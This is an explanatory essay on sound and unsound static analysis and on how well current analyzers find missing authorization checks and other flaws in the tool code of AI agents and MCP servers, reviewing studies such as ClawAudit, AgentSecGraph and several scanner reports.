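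### Two opposite meanings of "sound"

People who prove programs correct and people who hunt for bugs use the same two words the opposite way round:

| Guarantee | Verifiers call it | Testers often call it |
|---|---|---|
| The analyzer misses no fault | sound | complete |
| Every report is a real fault | complete | sound |

The word "sound" comes from logic, where a system is sound if it proves only valid arguments, as Xie, Naik and colleagues explain in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*. A verifier is meant to prove that a program is safe, so a sound one never clears an unsafe program, while a tester is meant to prove that a program has a bug, so a sound one never reports a bug that isn't there. Both uses fit the definition in DO-333, guidance on formal methods for aircraft software, that a sound method "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true" (quoted by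 Chapman in *Soundness, Evidence and Discipline in High-Assurance Software*).

Most analyzers do not try to find every fault. Testers call this giving up completeness, while verifiers call it giving up soundness. The literature on static analysis mostly uses the verifiers' term.

### Why no analyzer can be perfect

Suppose somebody had a perfect analyzer for unguarded actions. Take any program `p` that performs no consequential actions itself, and put it in front of a refund:

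```python
def tool():
    p()
    payments.refund(1182, 40)
```

The refund happens only if `p` eventually finishes. The perfect analyzer would report this tool if `p` finishes and clear it if `p` runs forever, so it could determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that, so the perfect analyzer can't exist. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

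The theorem rules out an automatic tool that, for every program, gives an answer, misses no faults and raises no false alarms. It allows a tool to have any of these properties without the others. For example, a tool that reports every consequential action is sound, and one that reports nothing raises no false alarms, but neither is very useful. The theorem also allows a perfect analyzer for some limited class of programs, or one that asks a person for help.

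The dominance test always gives an answer because it examines paths through the code, including some that no run may ever take. It would report the refund in `tool` whether or not `p` finishes. If `p` runs forever, the report is a false alarm, but few developers would mind adding a check there. Rice's theorem guarantees that hard cases like this exist, but it doesn't establish how often they occur in real agents.

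### Restricting the language: Astrée

Astrée is a sound analyzer for the C programs that control aircraft and similar machines. Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues designed it to prove that a program never divides by zero, overflows a number or reads past the end of an array (*A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, 2003). They wanted a proof because testing such systems is expensive and can't show that a failure is impossible.

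Astrée uses abstract interpretation, which executes the program on descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. The simplest description is a range. If `x` and `y` both lie between 0 and 10, then `x - y` lies between −10 and 10. That range includes zero, so Astrée must warn about a division by `x - y`, even if `x` is always larger than `y` in real runs. The analysis is sound because the ranges contain every value that a real run can produce, but it raises false alarms because they also contain values that no run produces.

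Blanchet and colleagues removed false alarms by adding more detailed descriptions. One kind records limits on the sum or difference of two variables, so it can express that `x - y` is at least 1. They started with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could assume that nearly every alarm was false and trace it to its cause. On the main 132,000-line program, the alarms fell from 1,200 to 11, and to three on some versions. They considered this precision essential because they estimated that, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, clearing the alarms by hand on a program of a few hundred thousand lines would take several person-years. According to *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012), later work removed every false alarm on a family of Airbus control programs of up to a million lines.

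To achieve this, Astrée was limited to a narrow range of programs. The flight software used no recursion, never allocated memory while running, and used pointers only to pass arguments. If a program contains something that Astrée doesn't support, the analyzer rejects it with an error message instead of reporting it as clean. According to the 2012 paper, Astrée can't analyze most C programs precisely and efficiently.

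Astrée also had an advantage that an authorization analyzer lacks. The C language determines what counts as a division by zero, so nobody had to write a policy.

*Sound Static Program Analysis in Modern Software Engineering*, by Ferrara, Hadarean and colleagues, reports on an October 2025 seminar of 36 specialists. It describes sound analysis as indispensable in safety-critical embedded systems but little used in desktop and web applications, where many companies rely on shallow checks of the code's form.

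### Leaving gaps on purpose

*In Defense of Soundiness*, a 2015 manifesto by Livshits and others, defends a compromise that most serious analyzers already used. A "soundy" analyzer covers every possible behaviour of most language features but deliberately ignores some behaviours of a few difficult ones. A typical difficult feature is JavaScript's `eval`, which runs text as code. Many analyzers treat `eval` as doing nothing unless they can work out what the text will be.

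The manifesto defends leaving out features like `eval` on practical grounds. An analyzer that assumed `eval` might do anything would slow down tracking behaviors that never happen, and its results would be too vague to use. The signatories knew of no sound whole-program analyzer that worked on industrial programs in a mainstream language. (Astrée is sound but accepts only a subset of C.) They objected that researchers often mentioned the gaps in their analyzers' coverage only in passing. They asked developers to list these gaps and measure how much they matter, since a guarantee that excludes `eval` is worth little if nearly every large JavaScript program uses it.

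In *An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer*, Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz measured how often the unsound assumptions of Clousot, a commercial analyzer for Microsoft's .NET platform, fail in practice. They spent two years listing these assumptions, such as that integer arithmetic never overflows. They then inserted a check wherever Clousot relied on one and ran the test suites of six open-source projects. Clousot had analyzed 33% of the methods soundly. Among the rest, the tests broke an assumption in 2 to 26% of the methods, but the researchers read those methods and found no error that Clousot had missed as a result.

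That is reassuring about ordinary bugs, but some of the same gaps would be dangerous in an analyzer for authorization. Clousot ignores the code that handles an error after it occurs. Python guards often refuse a request by raising an error, and a developer can accidentally cancel the refusal:

```python
def issue_refund(order_id, amount):
    try:
        access.require_owner(order_id)    # raises an error if the check fails
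    except PermissionError:
        log.warning("customer does not own this order")
    payments.refund(order_id, amount)
    return "refund issued"
```

If the customer doesn't own the order, the program writes to its log and pays the refund anyway. An analyzer with Clousot's gap would assume the program reaches the payment only when the check succeeds, so it wouldn't flag the tool.

### Reporting only demonstrable faults

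RacerD, an analyzer that Facebook used on its Android app, instead tries to avoid false alarms. It looks for data races in Java programs. A data race occurs when two parts of a program use the same memory at once, at least one of them changes it, and no shared lock prevents this. *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector* (Gorogiannis, O'Hearn and Sergey, 2018) reports that Facebook's developers fixed more than 2,500 races that RacerD found.

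The team tried to make RacerD miss fewer races. One engineer added an analysis of how references to objects escape from the code that creates them, and another added a check for whether two expressions refer to the same memory. Both additions caused too many false alarms to go into production. Gorogiannis and colleagues then asked whether a different guarantee could explain why the tool worked so well, and proved a "true positives theorem". Under certain assumptions, every race the analyzer reports can really happen. The main assumptions are that the program can take either branch of every condition and that it contains no recursion.

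The theorem holds for RacerDX, a modified version of RacerD that produced 10 to 57% fewer reports on the tested projects. Facebook kept RacerD in production. Gorogiannis and colleagues are confident that RacerDX would also have found thousands of races, so they see their result as evidence that an unsound analyzer can still have a principled design.

The assumption that a condition can go either way suits data races in Facebook's product code, where the use of a lock rarely depends on a condition. It suits authorization less well, because an authorization check usually is a condition. Suppose a tool stores the result of its ownership check in a variable called `allowed` and tests that variable just before the payment. An analyzer that assumed the test could go either way would report an unauthorized payment that can't happen.

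O'Hearn supplied a more general theory in 2020, called incorrectness logic. Bruni and Gori (2024), in *Program analysis*, set it beside the older logic of Tony Hoare, which serves to prove programs correct. Let post(c, P) be the set of all states in which code c can finish if it starts in a state that satisfies P. Then

- Hoare's {P} c {Q} means post(c, P) ⊆ Q, so every possible outcome is in Q.
- O'Hearn's [P] c [Q] means Q ⊆ post(c, P), so every outcome in Q is possible.

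Let c be a call to the original `issue_refund` for 40 dollars on order 1182, and let P state that the order belongs to another customer. To prove the tool safe in Hoare's logic, an analyzer has to cover every path and show that none ends in a payment. To prove it unsafe in O'Hearn's, the analyzer needs only one path that does. For the version with the `goodwill` option, it could follow the branch that skips the check and ignore the other. This saves a lot of work on a large program and produces an example that the developer can follow step by step.

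An analyzer built this way must still decide which faults to report, because some functions are dangerous only when a caller misuses them. Le, Raad and colleagues (2022) call such a fault latent in *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic*. They call a fault manifest if it can occur however the function is called. In the shop's agent, a helper that pays refunds without a check would have a latent fault, since its callers may do the checking. The fault in `issue_refund` is manifest because the model can call that tool directly with any order number.

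The analyzer Pulse-X looks for memory errors and, apart from memory leaks, reports almost only manifest ones. It found 15 new bugs in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and the maintainers fixed them all. A maintainer at first rejected one report, saying that the function `app_malloc` stops the program when it runs out of memory. Pulse-X's trace showed that the program had two functions with that name, and that the reported code called the other one, which lets the program continue. Two functions named `authorize` could easily be confused in the same way.

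Pulse-X has its own true positives theorem, but it still raised some false alarms. Le and colleagues attribute all of them to code the analyzer couldn't examine.

### A plugin the analyzer cannot read

Suppose the shop's agent loads a plugin when it starts, and the plugin adds a tool called `delete_customer` with no authorization check. The analyzer has the agent's source code but not the plugin's.

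The analyzer could assume that the plugin may be dangerous, but it would then report the line that loads the plugin on every build, even when the plugin is harmless. The developer could add a guard to the dispatcher so that no plugin tool could run without permission. But a Python plugin can replace other functions in the program while it loads, including the guard. If the analyzer accounts for that, it can't report any tool in the agent as safe, not even the repaired `issue_refund`. Smaragdakis (2016), one of the manifesto's signatories, discusses the same problem in Java, where a program can load a class whose name it computes while running. Smaragdakis's slides describe the assumption that it could be any class as "Too imprecise".

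The analyzer could instead assume that the plugin does nothing. The build would then pass, even though the shop has a tool that lets anyone who can influence the model delete customers. An analyzer that reports only faults it can demonstrate would also report nothing, because it has no plugin code to analyze.

Another option is to mark the plugin as unknown and let a person decide. Electronic Design's *What's the Difference Between Sound and Unsound Static Analysis?* describes a similar practice among sound tools, which usually list their assumptions so that someone can verify them by other means. Here the only assumption would be that the plugin adds no unguarded tools and changes no existing functions. A developer could read the plugin's source, find `delete_customer`, and fix it or remove the plugin. Any approval should apply only to the version the developer read, because the next release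 may add another tool.

| Treatment of code the analyzer cannot read | Result for this agent | What a clean report means |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the program, as Astrée does | an error message | no run performs a listed action without a guard |
| Assume the worst | a report on every build | the same, but an agent with plugins never gets one |
| Assume that it does nothing | clean | no unguarded action in the code the analyzer could read |
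| Report only demonstrable faults | clean | the analyzer could not demonstrate a fault |
| Mark it as unknown | one question for a person | no unguarded action, if the person answered every question correctly |

The two clean results in the table look identical to a developer, who can learn only from the analyzer's documentation that one covers all the readable code and the other comes with no guarantee about what the analyzer missed.

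### Does security need soundness more than ordinary bug finding does?

Xie and colleagues expected sound tools to be adopted where a single missed bug could be catastrophic, and named security-critical software as a likely case. The main argument is that attackers search for faults that would otherwise be triggered only by chance. For example, it is easy to write an artificial race that RacerD misses, but according to the slides for *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale*, a year of use at Facebook brought no reports of missed races apart from three caused by bugs in the analyzer. Programmers seldom write such contrived code by accident, but an attacker who writes a plugin can do it deliberately, using the analyzer's documented gaps as a guide.

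Even an attacker who can't change the code benefits from a single miss. Suppose an agent has 20 unguarded tools that are equally likely to cause an accident, and an analyzer has a recall of 95%. If the developer fixes everything it reports, accidents should fall by about 95%. But if the analyzer misses each tool independently, the chance that it finds all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. An attacker who tries every tool therefore has about a 64% chance of finding one that is still unguarded.

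The manifesto nevertheless lists security analysis among the uses that can tolerate unsoundness. The strongest reason is that developers can't fix faults in reports they don't read. Suppose a sound analyzer makes 400 reports on the same agent, of which 20 are real, and the developer gives up after reading 40 in no particular order. On average, the developer will find two of the faults. An unsound analyzer that makes 20 reports, 14 of them real, misses six faults, but a developer who reads the whole list can fix 14. The attacker still gets in either way, but has far fewer tools to choose from in the second case.

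The number of false alarms a sound analyzer raises depends partly on how many operations it has to judge. Blanchet and colleagues reported over 100,000 potentially faulty operations in their flight program, so a false-alarm rate of 5% would have meant thousands of false alarms. The shop's agent has only two consequential actions. An analyzer for unguarded actions must follow all the code that can reach them, but it makes at most one report for each action, plus one question for each piece of code it can't read. For an agent with 20 consequential actions and no plugins, a sound analyzer that wrongly flagged half of them would raise only ten false alarms.

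Developers can reduce that number by giving the analyzer more information. Xie and colleagues point out that a few annotations can turn a problem that no program can solve into one solvable in time proportional to the length of the code. They expected most practical sound tools to require some annotations. The shop's three-line policy table is one such annotation.

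## How accurate are analyzers on real agent code?

Existing analyzers for agents are not sound, so a developer who relies on one needs to know how much it misses and how many of its reports are wrong. Many published figures come from small tests. For example, Agent Audit's recall of 95% is based on 22 code samples that its own developers chose. Analyzers do much worse on real agents, which can have thousands of files, most of them harmless.

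### A test on 446 published flaws

OpenClaw, the agent that runs on a person's own computer, makes a good test case because its maintainers publish its security flaws. Between January 31 and May 15, 2026, they issued 602 advisories. Zhang and colleagues, the team that audited OpenClaw's source code, looked up the fix for each advisory and downloaded the files that the fix changed, as they stood just before it. They dropped the advisories whose fix they couldn't recover and those with no JavaScript or TypeScript code, which left 446. (An appendix counts only 365 advisories with a link to a fix in the database they used, so it is unclear where the other fixes came from.)

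The researchers used these advisories to build and test ClawAudit, a set of extra rules for existing analyzers (47 for Semgrep and 30 for CodeQL) that they presented in June 2026. They wrote the rules from the 229 advisories published before April 1. After finishing the rules, they collected the other 217 advisories and ran the analyzers on them once. This resembles real use, where a team writes rules from past flaws and hopes to catch future ones.

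Many of the rules look for a dangerous operation in a function that contains no guard. One published CodeQL query reports a call to `path.join`, which builds a file path, if an argument's name contains a word such as "input", "filename" or "requested". It stays silent if the same function also calls something like `startsWith` or `realpath`, which programmers often use to check paths. A rule of this kind for the shop's agent might be:

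```text
report a call to payments.refund
    if an argument's name contains "order"
    and the function calls nothing named authorize or require_owner
```

Like *kiff-scan*'s list of names, this rule would report both the faulty and the repaired `issue_refund`, and it would accept the version that calls `require_owner`, logs the refusal and issues the refund anyway.

On the 217 later advisories, the extra rules raised recall a great deal:

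| Analyzer | Standard rules | With ClawAudit's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep Pro, the paid version | 47 (21.7%) | 145 (66.8%) |
| CodeQL, extended security suite | 30 (13.8%) | 163 (75.1%) |

The two sets of standard rules together found 68 of the 217, or 31.3%. Zhang and colleagues say the rules missed the rest because they describe the operations of ordinary web applications, while an agent builds prompts, loads skills and passes a model's arguments to a shell.

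In all four configurations, recall on the later advisories was within four percentage points of recall on the earlier ones, so the rules also catch flaws that the researchers had not studied. Recall changed more for individual classes of flaw. CodeQL with the extra rules found 18 of the 20 earlier command injections but only 6 of the 10 later ones, though these samples are small. All the advisories concern one program with its own naming habits. The researchers expect many of the rules to work on similar agents but tested no others.

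### Results for authorization flaws

For flaws in authorization and authentication, Zhang and colleagues report results on all 446 advisories, including those they used to write the rules. Each cell shows recall with the standard rules, then with ClawAudit's rules added.

| Weakness | Advisories | Semgrep | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-863, incorrect authorization | 77 | 23.4% → 58.4% | 9.1% → 80.5% |
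| CWE-285, improper authorization | 18 | 16.7% → 66.7% | 0% → 83.3% |
| CWE-862, missing authorization | 10 | 10% → 50% | 0% → 40% |
| CWE-639, access through an identifier the user controls | 10 | 40% → 50% | 0% → 60% |
| CWE-306, missing authentication | 10 | 50% → 80% | 30% → 100% |

The most striking result is the rise from 0% to 83.3% for CWE-285, which the paper labels "missing authorization". In MITRE's catalogue, however, CWE-285 is the broader category of improper authorization, which includes checks that exist but are wrong. Missing authorization, the flaw in `issue_refund`, is CWE-862. Only ten advisories were of that kind, of which CodeQL found four and Semgrep found five.

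CodeQL did better than Semgrep on most of these classes. The researchers say this is because the guard is often in a helper function, and a CodeQL query can examine every call in the surrounding function, while their Semgrep rules match only a few fixed arrangements of code.

### What counts as finding a flaw

These recall figures use a generous definition, under which an analyzer gets credit for an advisory if it reports anything in any file that the fix changed. The shop's three tools share one file, so an analyzer that reported only the shell command in `run_report` would also get credit for finding the missing check in `issue_refund`.

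Zhang and colleagues matched whole files because fixes often move a check into another function or rewrite the code around it, so requiring the report and the fix to touch the same lines would reject many correct reports. File-level matching can also reject a correct report, when the analyzer reports the true cause in a file that the fix didn't change. It also accepts reports that point to the wrong line, so an analyzer that reported the first line of every file would have a recall of 100%.

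A rough calculation shows how much luck could contribute. On a current copy of OpenClaw, Semgrep with the extra rules made 3,473 reports in a repository of 16,433 files, about one report for every five files. If these reports were scattered at random, the chance of at least one report in a fix that changed *k* files would be about

1 − e^(−0.21*k*)

which is 19% for one file and 47% for three. The real share of lucky hits could be lower, because reports tend to cluster in a few files. It could also be higher, because security fixes tend to change the kind of code that these rules look for.

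The figures for authorization deserve particular caution. Only four of the 30 CodeQL queries concern authentication or authorization. The other 26 look for problems such as unsafe file paths and leaked credentials, but a report from any of them in the right file also counts. Zhang and colleagues say that rules struggle to detect authorization bypass, yet CodeQL's recall for CWE-863 was 80.5%, slightly above its 77.1% for all flaws. They attribute this to authorization helpers with recognizable names, but reports about something else in the same file could also explain part of it.

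Running the same rules on repaired files would help distinguish between the two explanations, since a rule that detects the flaw should produce no warning after the fix. The OpenClaw benchmark has no repaired versions, but in FLINT's comparison on web applications, Semgrep flagged the repaired versions almost as often as the vulnerable ones.

The comparison with the standard rules is also weakened because each test case contained only the files that the fix changed. That is enough for a rule that examines one function, but a taint query may need to follow data from a missing file. The standard CodeQL suite relies heavily on taint queries, so its 13.8% may understate what it would find in a complete program, provided that it finished running.

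### Three correct reports out of 25

To estimate precision, Zhang and colleagues ran both analyzers on all of OpenClaw as it stood on June 5, 2026. Outside test files, Semgrep with ClawAudit's rules produced 3,473 findings and CodeQL produced 3,756. One reviewer examined 25 findings from each analyzer. Three of the 25 were correct in each sample, a precision of 12%.

A finding counts as "right" here if the code matched the rule's pattern. A match doesn't prove a vulnerability, because the function can be harmless if no outsider can influence its arguments.

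A sample of 25 leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the reviewer had drawn the reports at random from the full list, three correct ones would give a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5% to 31% for the share of reports that are correct. On average, a developer would read 40 reports to find a correct one at the low end and about three at the high end.

But the sample was not a random draw from the full list. The researchers stratified it by rule, which means that they spread the 25 reports over the rules that had fired. This gives a better view of how the rules differ, but it gives a rule with five reports about as much weight as a rule with 500. Overall precision is a weighted average,

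P = Σ (Nᵣ / N) pᵣ

where Nᵣ is the number of reports from rule r, N is the total, and pᵣ is that rule's precision. Suppose one rule makes 900 reports, of which 9 are right, and another makes 100, of which 50 are right. The precision of the whole list is 5.9%. A reviewer who reads ten reports from each rule will find about five correct ones among the 20 and might conclude that precision is 25%.

The precision across all 3,473 reports on OpenClaw is probably below the sample's 12%, because the rules with the most reports were the least accurate. Fewer than about 417 of the reports are therefore likely to be real problems. Three broad rules, which cover file paths, file writes and parsing data without a size limit, produced no correct reports in the sample. The six correct reports came from six different narrow rules, including one that looks for authorization functions that allow access by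 default and one that looks for a sandbox that is off by default.

At ten minutes a report, triaging the Semgrep list alone would take one person more than 14 working weeks. A team could run only the narrow rules, as the researchers recommend, but the 66.8% recall is for the full set, and recall would fall by an unknown amount with fewer rules.

Zhang and colleagues trace the false alarms to the design of the rules. Most rules judge from a value's name whether an attacker controls it, so they treat a variable called `filename` as suspect even when the program set it from a fixed list. Many guards are also in helper modules, where the Semgrep rules can't detect them and the CodeQL queries sometimes miss them. The researchers also tuned the rules to miss as little as possible. On the whole repository, the standard CodeQL queries that finished produced only 216 reports. Adding ClawAudit increased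 the number of reports about 17-fold and recall on the later advisories about fivefold.

### Queries that never finished

A proper taint analysis would remove many of the false alarms that come from guessing by name, but it may take too long. Zhang and colleagues ran the 104 standard CodeQL queries on the full repository with a four-hour limit for each, using a machine with 64 cores and 256 GB of memory. Twenty-one queries didn't finish, including `js/command-injection`, which is intended for faults like the one in `run_report`.

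ClawAudit's own queries took seconds to minutes because they mostly analyze one function at a time. The researchers limit their conclusion to this repository and these settings, and they used a CodeQL version from December 2025. GitHub has released several versions since. Still, a developer who ran the standard suite on OpenClaw and got a short list of reports would need to notice that a fifth of the queries had contributed nothing to it.

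### Flaws that depend on what the developer intended

Some flaws remained hard for either analyzer to find, such as incomplete denylists (CWE-184), where a program's list of forbidden items lacks an entry. ComfyUI's list, for example, banned `open` but not `io.FileIO`. With ClawAudit's rules, Semgrep found six of the 16 advisories in this class and CodeQL found eight. An incomplete list looks the same in code as a complete one, so an analyzer can report the gap only if its rules specify what the list should contain.

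Leaks of sensitive information (CWE-200) raise a similar problem, because nothing in the language distinguishes a password from any other text. Semgrep found four of the ten advisories, while CodeQL found eight. For access through a user-controlled identifier (CWE-639), an analyzer lacks information about which user may use which resource. A rule can search for an authorization helper by name, but only if the code calls one in similar places.

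Zhang and colleagues suggest inferring the missing policies from earlier fixes and from how the rest of the program handles the same resources. Engler and colleagues use this approach, which should work better on a program as large as OpenClaw than on the shop's agent.

### Possible guards in 67 repositories

AgentSecGraph, which Cui presented in October 2026, covers more programs but checks only whether the code near a sensitive operation contains a possible guard. It found one for 3,075 of the 23,866 operations (12.88%) it identified in 67 repositories.

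The definition of a guard is broad. It includes authentication checks, lists of allowed values, checks on the form of the input, path restrictions, sandboxes and resource limits. Only some of these are authorization. The share varied widely with the kind of operation:

| Operation | Number found | With a possible guard |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting files | 583 | 51.3% |
| Running code built at run time | 55 | 41.8% |
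| Reading files | 4,182 | 25.4% |
| Sending messages or email | 164 | 19.5% |
| Writing files | 5,013 | 12.6% |
| Running commands | 2,722 | 11.6% |
| Calling external tools | 5,344 | 1.4% |

Calls to external tools are the largest group and have the fewest visible guards, which lowers the overall figure. The check for such a call may well be on the server that provides the tool, outside the code that AgentSecGraph analyzes.

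Some of the other 87% of operations may have guards that AgentSecGraph missed, because it looks only at nearby code and recognizes only familiar kinds of check. Others don't need a guard, such as a command that consists entirely of fixed text.

The size of the error depends on how many real guards the analyzer recognizes. Call that share *s*, and suppose that the analyzer never mistakes other code for a guard. The share of operations that really have a guard is then 12.88% divided by *s*:

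| Share of real guards recognized (*s*) | Operations that really have a guard | Operations without a guard, among those where none was visible |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.9% | 100% |
| 50% | 25.8% | 85% |
| 20% | 64.4% | 41% |

The same count of 3,075 could come from a corpus where guards are rare or from one where most operations have them. MCPAuthChecker's developers measured a similar share of about 90% for their analyzer, but it follows calls between functions. Cui's nearest equivalent is a study of nine cases from two repositories, in which AgentSecGraph's output included all five known guards. That is a good result, but with only five guards, the 95% confidence interval for the true share extends down to 48%.

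Cui also compiled a list of 344 operations in the same two repositories to measure how many the analyzer finds. Independent reviewers had not finished labeling the operations, so Cui reports no precision or recall.

The 22 behaviours that Cui reproduced are consistent with the calculation, since 20 had protections or limits on their use and only one was a confirmed vulnerability. Cui did not choose these cases at random, and language models helped decide which ones people examined first, so they can't serve as an estimate for all 23,866 operations. But they show that a dangerous operation that a model can reach is often safe for reasons that can only be found by examining it more closely.

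AgentSecGraph analyzed all 67 repositories in 51 minutes on a laptop, using one process. It was much faster than the CodeQL queries that failed to finish one repository in four hours, probably mainly because it does much less analysis. For JavaScript and TypeScript, it doesn't build a full model of the code.

### "83% of tool calls had no guard"

Scanner developers have published some far more alarming figures. In *What I found scanning 3 AI agent codebases for unguarded tool calls*, Guarnelli counted 669 functions that perform consequential actions in three TypeScript projects: OpenClaw, the agent framework Mastra, and OpenAI's kit for building agents in JavaScript. Guarnelli reported that 553 of these functions, or 83%, had no guard of any kind.

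The post adds that none of the 669 were "confirmed", which is the scanner's label for a function that a developer has marked with the comment `checked:ok`. The three projects don't use this scanner-specific comment, so the count had to be zero whether or not any of the functions were safe.

The scanner counts a guard only if it is in the same function or in a decorator directly above that function. Guarnelli says that guards often sit in middleware or a gateway instead, and that an unguarded call is not necessarily vulnerable. OpenAI's framework packages had the worst figure, with 31 of 33 functions unguarded, but a framework leaves many decisions about guards to the developers who build on it.

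The scanner also counts any function that contains a matching operation as a "tool call", whether or not the model can call it. For example, it would count a routine that deletes temporary files when OpenClaw starts, even if no registry lists that routine. The scanner can't distinguish such functions from real tools without recovering the registry.

The scanner applied its "destructive" label, which mostly means running a command, 486 times. Running commands is much of what OpenClaw is for, as Guarnelli acknowledges. The scanner also found 214 file deletions and three database deletions. One function can have several labels, so these counts may overlap. The post opens with functions that can charge a card, but its table of results lists no payments.

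The post also reports that the scanner found no authorization check in 576 of the 669 functions, or 86%. The main figure is lower, at 83%, because it counts a function as guarded if it has any kind of guard, including a limit on how often the program retries a failed call, which would not stop a refund to the wrong customer.

In Guarnelli's first check of the scanner on OpenClaw, about 30% of the sampled reports were false. The scanner had treated a text-search method named `exec` as the function of the same name that runs a command. It had also classified an operation on an object with "SANDBOX" in its name as a database deletion, because the word contains the letters "db". Correcting the patterns cut the reports from 471 to 419. Guarnelli gives no error rate for the corrected version.

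An earlier post, Guarnelli's *We Scanned 16 AI Agent Repos*, used a similar scanner for Python and found no guard on 76% of tool calls. Guarnelli estimated the share of false alarms at 15 to 20%, mostly from `.save()` calls that saved a configuration or a file rather than changing a database. The estimate covers only calls mistaken for dangerous actions and leaves out guards that the scanner failed to recognize, which are probably the larger source of error.

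The post also claims that more dangerous actions are less likely to have guards. Cui's results don't support this, since file deletion had the highest share of possible guards of any operation type. The two studies used different programs and different definitions, so neither is conclusive.

Some individual findings are more informative than the percentages. In Khoj, an open-source assistant, the scanner flagged a function that lets the model delete and replace a user's stored memories. Guarnelli reports that the function doesn't require confirmation or validate the new content. A developer can read the function, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and add a check if it isn't. The scans therefore have some value as a list of places to look, even if many of the 553 functions prove to be safe.

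### Two scans of MCP servers

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, which reports what a server can do but not whether it has guards. Its static part searches code and tool descriptions for keywords. On nine deliberately vulnerable servers, this part flagged both of the Python ones and none of the seven in JavaScript, which it doesn't yet support. A second part, which runs the server in a sandbox, flagged all nine.

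In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) ran three analyzers on 222 popular Python servers and found at least one weakness in 191 of them. Missing authorization (CWE-862) made up 30.4% of the 15,962 findings and appeared in 154 servers (69%).

That 69% is far above the roughly 24% of servers in which MCPAuthChecker found no authorization check, but both the samples and the methods differ. Kumar and colleagues used a language model to draft 54 of their queries from MITRE's description of each weakness. They then refined these queries until they ran without errors, but a query that runs can still report the wrong code.

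### What general-purpose analyzers now cover

Most companies already have a general-purpose analyzer and would prefer not to add another. CodeQL's support for agents has grown during 2026, mainly in detecting untrusted input that reaches the model's prompt. Its experimental Python query for prompt injection dates from February, according to GitHub's *CodeQL 2.24.1 improves Maven private registry support and improves query accuracy* (2026). The July version added a similar query for JavaScript and TypeScript and now treats more functions in the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google SDKs as prompt sinks, according to GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0 (2026-07-08)* (2026).

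To find the faults in the shop's tools, CodeQL would also have to track the model's reply, recognize the functions in `TOOLS` as callable by the model, and treat `payments.refund` as requiring an authorization check. The July notes list no query that does any of this.

The same release also lets CodeQL follow a Python object that one method stores in an attribute, such as `self.payments`, and another method uses. This general improvement may help indirectly, because many agents store their connections to outside services this way. According to GitHub, users of its code-scanning service get each new version automatically.

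GitHub also offers a scanner based on AI instead of fixed rules. In October, GitHub announced that the scanner would check proposed code changes in languages and frameworks that CodeQL doesn't cover (*AI Scan for pull requests generally available*, 2026). Its findings are advisory, so unlike CodeQL alerts, they can't block a change. Two weeks later, GitHub extended the scanner to whole repositories and said it finds problems that rule-based analysis can miss (*AI Scan for repositories in public preview*, 2026). A missing ownership check could be one of them, although GitHub doesn't promise this in the announcement.

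Independent tests give some idea of how well the standard rules in Semgrep and Snyk Code handle agents. Semgrep's rules missed most of the OpenClaw advisories, and both analyzers missed more than two-thirds of the MCP server flaws on which Hou and colleagues tested MCP-BiFlow. The low scores reflect the rules more than the engines. ClawAudit tripled Semgrep's recall without changing Semgrep, but it produced a very long list of reports. A company already using one of these analyzers could therefore get further by writing a few narrow rules for its own tools and authorization functions than by waiting for general support.

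### The measurements side by side

The table lists the figures from these studies, with Agent Audit and MCP-BiFlow for comparison. A dash means the results don't include that figure. Only Agent Audit has recall and precision from the same test, which used code samples chosen for their flaws.

| Study | Corpus | What counts as a hit | Recall | Precision | Who built the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
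| ClawAudit, later advisories | 217 OpenClaw advisories | any report in a file that the fix changed | 66.8% (Semgrep), 75.1% (CodeQL) | — | its developers, from the maintainers' advisories |
| ClawAudit, live code | 16,433 OpenClaw files | the code matches the rule's pattern | — | 3 of 25 for each analyzer | its developers, with one reviewer |
| AgentSecGraph | 23,866 operations in 67 repositories | a possible guard near the operation | — | — | its developer |
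| Guarnelli, TypeScript | 669 functions in 3 projects | an action with no recognized guard in the function | — | about 70% in a first sample, before corrections | the scanner's developer |
| Guarnelli, Python | 16 repositories | an action with no recognized guard in the function | — | 80 to 85%, by the developer's estimate | the scanner's developer |
| mcp-sec-audit, static part | 9 deliberately vulnerable servers | any risky capability | 2 of 9 | — | outsiders, as a public collection |
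| MCP-in-SoS | 222 Python MCP servers | any match that maps to a CWE entry | — | — | its developers |
| Agent Audit | 42 flaws in 22 code samples | a report of a labeled flaw | 95% | 87% | its developers |
| MCP-BiFlow | 32 known flaws in MCP servers | a report of the known flaw | 94% | — | its developers, from public reports |

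## Why have developers acted on some analyzers and ignored others?

A correct report improves security only if a developer fixes the code. Developers at Facebook once ignored almost every report from one analyzer, even though its builders estimated its false alarm rate at under 20%. After Facebook changed how it delivered the same reports, developers fixed most of the problems reported.

*Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015), a paper about Google's platform for running analyzers, attributes the low use of analyzers to false alarms, confusing output and a poor fit with how developers work. It draws partly on a 2013 study in which Johnson and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, and reports that many of that study's conclusions match Google's experience. Twenty interviews can show what developers complain about, but not how much each complaint matters. Company records are better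 evidence of that, although nearly all of them come from the people who built the analyzers.

### Old bugs on a list, new bugs in code review

Google first tried FindBugs, a Java analyzer from the University of Maryland. In 2006 it began running FindBugs every night on its whole codebase and putting the results on a web dashboard where developers could look up the bugs in their projects, but few did. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018), the dashboard was outside developers' usual routine and mixed new problems with old ones.

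The FindBugs team then sorted the reports by hand and filed the important ones as bugs. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the backlog of 9,473 warnings. They reviewed 3,954 and filed bug reports for 1,746, but fixed only 640, which is 16% of the warnings they reviewed and just under 7% of the backlog. Many warnings described real bugs that nobody considered important enough to fix.

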